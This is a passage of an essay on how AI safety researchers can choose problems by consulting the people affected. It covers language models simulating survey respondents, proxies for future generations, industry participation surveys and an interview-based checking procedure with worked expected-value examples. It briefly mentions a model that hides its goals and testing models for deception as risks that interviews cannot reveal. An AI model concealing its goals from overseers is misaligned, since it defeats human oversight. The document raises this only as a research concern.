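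Researchers have tested whether language models can stand in for survey respondents, with mixed results. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real respondents, including their age, race and politics, and the model reproduced the voting patterns of many American groups quite closely. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT on how warmly Americans feel towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and gay people. Its averages were close to those of a national survey, but its answers varied too little. When the researchers used the simulated data to estimate how traits such as age or education relate to those feelings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on the real survey, and about a third of these showed a relationship in the wrong direction.

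So a simulated sample can get the average right and still mislead anyone who wants to know which people disagree and why. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they compared four models with 3,200 human participants. When asked to speak as a member of a particular group, the models often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members, and they portrayed the members as too similar to each other. Designers who imagine disabled people instead of asking them make much the same mistake.

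A model predicts a person's survey answers better when it has more information about them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a model, which then answered survey questions as that person. It matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did 85% as well as they did (0.69 / 0.81). Models given only demographic descriptions scored about 71% on this ratio.

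The result is impressive, but it depends on having already talked to each person for two hours, and it may not carry over to new subjects. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues built similar "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of questions and tested them on 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged only about 0.2. All of these tests used older models, and newer ones may well be more accurate.

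Predicting survey answers more accurately would solve only part of the difficulty in choosing research problems. A survey offers a fixed list of answers, but the most valuable thing a beneficiary can contribute is often a need nobody has listed. A model might identify such a need if people have written about it. It is less likely to identify the needs of people who have written little, such as autistic adults without speech or families afraid of a child-welfare agency. Researchers would also have the fewest real answers from these people to check the model against.

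Researchers could sensibly test a questionnaire on simulated respondents, fix the confusing questions, and then give it to people. If they used a model in place of the people, they would have no way of knowing when it was wrong.

### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Future people are the extreme case of those who cannot be asked. They cannot boycott a study or refuse to use a device, and by the time they can complain, the researchers who chose the problem may be dead. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed a method called Future Design, in which some participants play the role of a later generation and argue on its behalf.

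Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues (2017) used a laboratory game in Japan to test whether having someone speak for future generations changes a group's choices. Groups of three took turns, each representing one generation. A group could take 3,600 yen, which cut later groups' possible earnings by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave later groups no worse off. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to speak for future generations. These groups chose the 2,700 yen option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary groups.

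The difference is large, but persuasion may explain little of it. Suppose each ordinary player has a 35% chance of favouring the generous option and the majority decides. At least two of three players will then favour it 28% of the time, as in the experiment. If one player is already committed to it, only one of the other two has to agree. That happens 1 − 0.65² = 58% of the time, almost exactly the rate Kamijo and colleagues observed. The real groups talked before deciding, so this simple model does not describe what happened. Still, giving future people one seat in three could produce most of the effect even if nobody changed their mind.

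In a field trial in 2015 and 2016, the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, asked residents to help plan for 2060. Some groups discussed the plan as themselves, and others imagined they were living in the town in 2060. Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019) report that the present-day groups mostly extended current concerns, while the imagined future residents proposed more ambitious measures and were more willing to take on difficult problems. Pairs of groups then negotiated a joint list, and more than half of its measures came from the imagined future residents.

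This is closer to problem selection than most of the AI consultations were, since residents proposed what the town should work on. It shows that the exercise changes what people propose, but not whether the residents of 2060 will be grateful for those proposals.

Some countries have created standing offices to represent future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but not overrule them. Such offices depend on the goodwill of living politicians, because future people cannot vote to protect them. Israel's parliament created a similar commission in 2001 but did not replace the first commissioner when that term ended in 2006. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy a few years later.

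### What stand-ins for the future get wrong

Proxies tend to project their own values onto the people they represent. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that when people predicted a relative's wishes about life-sustaining treatment, their predictions resembled their own wishes more than the relative's, even though the two knew each other well. The researchers could check those predictions against the relative's actual wishes, but nobody can check a prediction about what people will want in 2060 until then.

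In the laboratory game, later players simply wanted more money, but real future people may want things that today's proxies would not think of. In 1955, a conscientious spokesperson for the deaf people of 2000 would probably have asked for better speech training, because hardly any linguists yet recognised signing as a language. That request would have sent researchers in a direction that many Deaf people later opposed.

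A more basic objection is that what future people want depends on what people do now. Deaf children may grow up equally glad of cochlear implants or of signing, depending on which they were raised with. A generation that grows up relying on AI companions may see nothing wrong with them, while a generation without them might find the idea sad. Asking what future people will prefer therefore doesn't settle which future to create, because each possible generation may prefer its own.

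The philosopher Derek Parfit made the problem harder in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by pointing out that large policies change which people exist after a century or two, because they affect who meets whom and when people have children. Those future people can hardly complain that another policy would have been better for them, because they would not have been born under it. Parfit still thought it could be wrong to bring about a worse future, even if nobody in it was worse off than they would otherwise have been. But then the reason for avoiding it cannot be that particular future people would reject it.

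### The case for keeping later choices open

One response is to leave future people able to decide for themselves rather than guess what they will want. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued in 1989 that each generation should conserve the range of options available to the next. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already shown in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision has a value of its own when better information is on its way, so keeping options open can be worth some sacrifice.

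In a simple example with invented numbers, people today can fix rule A permanently, fix rule B permanently, or leave the choice open. Future people will get 10 units of benefit from the rule they prefer and nothing from the other. There is a 60% chance that they will prefer A, and keeping the choice open reduces the benefit by 2 units.

| Decision today | If they prefer A (60%) | If they prefer B (40%) | Expected benefit |
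|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fix B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave it open | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leaving the choice open is best here, and would be as long as it lost less than 4 units. If the chance that they will prefer A rises to 95%, fixing A yields 9.5, which is better than leaving the choice open. Leaving it open is therefore most valuable when nobody can predict what people will want, which is also when proxies are least reliable.

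In AI, work of this kind includes developing ways to correct or withdraw a system after its release, and to stop one company or government from setting permanent rules for everyone else. Researchers can do this without knowing much about what people in 2100 will prefer. They do have to assume that those people will want to make their own choices, but that seems safer than most assumptions about them.

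The argument for flexibility has limits. If people come to like whichever rule they grow up with, making rule A permanent gives them 10 units, and giving something up for flexibility looks like a waste. Someone who still prefers flexibility must think it matters that people choose for themselves, apart from how satisfied they end up. Deciding which options to protect is also a value judgement, because nobody can protect them all. Keeping it possible for anyone to build an engineered virus, for example, could deprive later generations of every other choice.

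Delay can also harm people who are alive now. The critics of Spectrum 10K had a good argument for waiting, since a team can publish genetic findings later but can't take them back. But Baron-Cohen cites an estimate that autistic people die 18 years earlier than others on average. If the study would have led to better health care, waiting would harm them.

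## How can a safety researcher use this record when choosing a problem?

Before committing to a project, a safety researcher can spend a few weeks finding out whether the people it is for have the problem it is meant to solve. Delay has drawbacks too, so the inquiry should be short, and it is worth doing only if the answers could change the plan. AI developers provide few examples to follow, because although they consult people fairly often, they mostly do so after the problem is chosen.

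### What AI developers do now

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice with commercial practice. It draws on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 AI practitioners, and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions, but only 11% of the practitioners gave a reason of that kind for involving anyone. The most common reason was to understand people's needs (58%), but the interviewees mostly talked about making something that customers would buy.

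Of the 130 practitioners sampled, about 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. That is about 36 and five people respectively, so at least 31 of the 36 had left the public out. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, and 11% had involved such people.

Practitioners most often involved outsiders by having them test prototypes (42%) or usability (41%), by which point the system already had a purpose. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with users or other affected people. Three had used outside views to check whether a project should go ahead. One described pressure from management to "get the answers that we want".

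These figures probably make the industry look better than it is, because the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and may have attracted people who care about it. But most respondents came from an online survey panel, and the study was not specifically about safety research.

Academic projects that set out to be participatory do better, though researchers still usually start the recruitment. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 such projects recruited people. Researchers initiated it in 24 projects and participants in five. People joined at problem formulation in eight projects and took part at every stage in 11, so at most 19 of the 37 let them influence the choice of problem. Kim and colleagues picked projects for variety, so the counts do not show what is typical.

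They also interviewed five researchers, three of whom said the non-profit organisations they had worked with no longer used the algorithms. In some cases, the researchers had moved to other universities or the organisation had changed how it collected data. A tool can therefore fall out of use after its makers leave, even if they asked people what they needed.

It is much less clear whether participation improves AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that practitioners are beginning to engage users and outside experts, with a good deal of friction. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments.

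The most direct case for bringing the public into AI safety comes from a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report its conclusions and give four reasons for collective input:

- Affected people know about failures that developers miss.
- Outsiders can offset developers' conflicts of interest.
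- People should have a say in systems that affect them.
- Wider participation keeps knowledge from concentrating in a few large companies.

The first two reasons apply strongly to problem selection, since a company has little incentive to look for problems that its own products cause. But François and colleagues argue for these reasons without testing them. They list ten places where public input could enter, including training data, incident reports, the instructions given to a model, and government policy, but the list doesn't include the choice of which safety problems to research. More than 45 experts and practitioners worked on the meeting's own research agenda.

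### A procedure for checking the problem

The cases in assistive technology, development and medicine suggest six steps, although nobody has tested them as a set. Suppose a researcher wants to build a warning that appears when a chatbot's answer about medicines is probably wrong. The researcher would:

1. Name the beneficiary as narrowly as possible: adults who take several medicines and ask a chatbot about them.
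2. Write down the assumed need: these people often cannot tell whether to trust an answer, and they want help deciding.
3. Fix the answer that would end the project: out of 12 people interviewed, two or fewer say that doubt about an answer has ever affected what they did.
4. Ask about problems before showing any solution: "What happened the last time you asked a chatbot about a medicine?"
5. Include likely opponents, such as people who are tired of warnings and pharmacists who might get more phone calls.
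6. Look for workarounds that people already use, such as asking two chatbots or reading the leaflet in the box.

Naming the beneficiary helps because "users" is too vague and leaves out everyone else. François and colleagues complain that discussions of AI safety concentrate on direct users, and compare this with car safety, where a large car may appeal to its buyer but make the road more dangerous for pedestrians. In the medicine example, when a husband asks the chatbot about his wife's tablets, the user is not the person taking them.

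Writing down the need gives the people interviewed something specific to disagree with, and lets an outsider see later whether their answers changed it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that independent assessors check whether evidence supports a team's formulation of the problem and whether stakeholders' input reached the final version. A researcher can make that check easy by keeping both the first and final versions.

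A researcher should choose the stopping rule before the first interview, because almost any set of conversations contains some encouragement. In theory, the rule above works well. Twelve randomly chosen patients would trigger it only about 2% of the time if half of all such patients had the problem, and about 89% of the time if only one in ten did. A rare but deadly problem would need a different rule, since one credible report might be reason enough to continue.

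Researchers should ask people about their problems before showing them a prototype, because people tend to be polite about a prototype in front of whoever made it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, interviewed 450 people in Bangalore and found them about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. With a foreign interviewer who needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. People preferred the interviewer's device even when it was obviously worse.

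Novelty has a similar effect. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that differed only in appearance and in an "old" or "new" label. Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". The label had much less effect on how well people performed.

So a researcher who demonstrates a new safety feature and hears that people like it has learned very little. Asking people about past events should reduce the bias, because they have nothing in front of them to praise. Neither experiment tested this, though, and people may still exaggerate a problem that the interviewer obviously cares about.

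Likely opponents are the hardest people to recruit. All five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal contacts. One warned that if you stay close to home, "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Approaching strangers is slower and often fails. Another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Kim and colleagues recommend recording refusals too, since they can show which groups a project is missing and why.

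Another interviewee thought a small, biased sample was better than none. That is true for finding flaws, because one wheelchair user can point out that a delivery robot blocks the ramp. But approval from ten friendly contacts is a poor reason to feel reassured about an idea, since they may all have overlooked the same thing.

Workarounds are useful evidence because people have already put effort into them. Dana Lewis's attempts to make her glucose alarm louder showed that the problem was real and what a better alarm would have to do. A good workaround can also show that a new device is unnecessary, as the white cane did for the vibrating shoe. If people have no workaround, the researcher has to ask whether they don't care much about the problem or lack the time, money or skill to do anything about it.

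Sometimes the inquiry will reveal a real problem that needs no AI research. For example, patients might mainly want a pharmacist who answers the phone. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should begin by understanding the problem, without assuming that AI is the solution. A safety researcher who can't help with the problem they find should look for another one they can work on. Funders have more freedom, and Mihalcea and colleagues recommend that they consult community partners when writing calls for proposals, before researchers have committed to projects.

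### Is the inquiry worth three weeks?

A hypothetical example shows how little an inquiry has to achieve to be worthwhile. A researcher has 50 weeks and an idea with a 40% chance of addressing a real need. If the project's value is proportional to the weeks spent on it times that chance, starting at once gives an expected value of 50 × 0.40 = 20.

Three weeks of inquiry leave 47 weeks for the project. The inquiry pays for itself if:

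47 × new chance > 20

The new chance therefore has to exceed 20 / 47, or 42.6%. If the inquiry raises it to 55%, the expected value is 47 × 0.55, or about 25.9, which is 29% more than before. Longer inquiries have to achieve more:

| Weeks of inquiry | Weeks left | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 40.8% |
| 3 | 47 | 42.6% |
| 6 | 44 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 40 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 66.7% |

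Interviews can't make an unneeded project needed, so they raise the chance of doing needed work only if the researcher is willing to change the project. For the same reason, consultation helps in the earlier selection model only when it comes before the choice. A researcher who will go ahead regardless of the answers still has a 40% chance but three fewer weeks, so the expected value falls to 18.8.

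How accurate do the interviews have to be? Suppose the researcher drops any idea that the inquiry rejects and takes up another that also has a 40% chance. Let *d* be the probability that the inquiry rejects an idea nobody needs, and *f* the probability that it wrongly rejects a good one. The researcher keeps a good first idea with probability 0.40 × (1 − *f*), and drops the first idea with probability 0.40*f* + 0.60*d*. Since 40% of the replacements are good, the new chance is:

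0.40 × (1 − *f*) + 0.40 × (0.40*f* + 0.60*d*) = 0.40 + 0.24 × (*d* − *f*)

To break even, *d* has to exceed *f* by only about 0.11. Reaching 55% takes a difference of about 0.63. The 12 interviews in the medicine example would give a difference of about 0.87 if each idea addressed a problem that either 50% or 10% of people had, and if the interviewees were a random sample and answered accurately. Real interviews will give a smaller difference, but it can be much smaller and still justify the three weeks.

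The example makes several other assumptions:

- Every week of work is equally valuable. If a project produces nothing until the final month, losing three weeks could cost far more than 6% of its value. If the last weeks go on polishing, the inquiry costs almost nothing.
- Every real need is equally important, and the researcher is equally good at meeting all of them. Someone who leaves their speciality may find a more important problem and make less progress on it.
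- An unneeded project is worth zero. If it could do harm, as a badly designed safety measure might, finding out early is worth more.
- The researcher can reach the right people within three weeks. One of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' study left out a group because including it could have added years, partly for ethics approval.

The calculation also leaves out the time of the people interviewed. Twelve one-hour conversations take little time, but the same few organisations may receive many such requests. Kim and colleagues found that researchers needed funding to pay their community partners. François and colleagues cite research on blood donation in which payment could reduce participation, so money may put off some individual volunteers, but that is a weak reason not to pay an organisation whose staff are doing the work.

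A dozen interviews would be far too few to set a whole field's agenda, and a funder would do better with something like a James Lind Alliance partnership.

### When the procedure needs changing

In basic research, there may be no beneficiary to interview. A mathematician who studies why neural networks generalise cannot name a patient or a chatbot user who needs the theorem. The closest substitute is to ask the next person who would use the result, perhaps an engineer who tests models for deception, what they would do differently if the theorem were true. If neither of them can think of anything, the work may still be worth doing out of curiosity, but the case for calling it safety research is weak. Asking colleagues does not reveal what the public needs, because they may share the mathematician's blind spots.

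The procedure also needs changing for risks that beneficiaries cannot yet observe. Even in the medicine example, someone who took the wrong dose and never found out cannot report it, so the researcher could also ask a pharmacist to check a sample of real answers. For a danger such as a model that hides its goals, the researcher would find no victims through interviews and, following the stopping rule, would end the project for a bad reason. The researcher should instead use technical evidence to judge whether such a danger is plausible.

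People can still say which outcomes they would find worst and what they would give up to avoid them. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes three workshops with 8, 6 and 43 participants. In the first two, members of the public, including priests, journalists and retirees, completed stories that began after something "extraordinary" or "awful" had happened with an AI agent. The stories cannot show how likely an event is, and a few dozen people cannot speak for everyone, but the method lets people discuss a technology they have not yet lived with.

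AI companies could similarly ask the public what levels of risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google DeepMind had done so. People not yet born cannot be asked, so a researcher would have to rely on an imperfect proxy for them.

Some information is unsafe to share. For example, a researcher who studies whether chatbots can help someone make a dangerous virus should not show volunteers the prompts that work. But without revealing any dangerous details, the researcher can ask microbiologists how often a filter blocks their legitimate work, and ask the public how much inconvenience they would accept for better protection. A few vetted specialists can review the dangerous details in confidence.

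The researcher can also publish part of the record. Mushkani lets people request redaction or restricted disclosure of sensitive details in the catalogue of participatory AI projects, and argues that every entry should state who took part, which decisions they influenced and how. A safety team could publish those facts and withhold its technical findings. Someone outside the team should decide what to withhold, because researchers can also use secrecy to avoid criticism.
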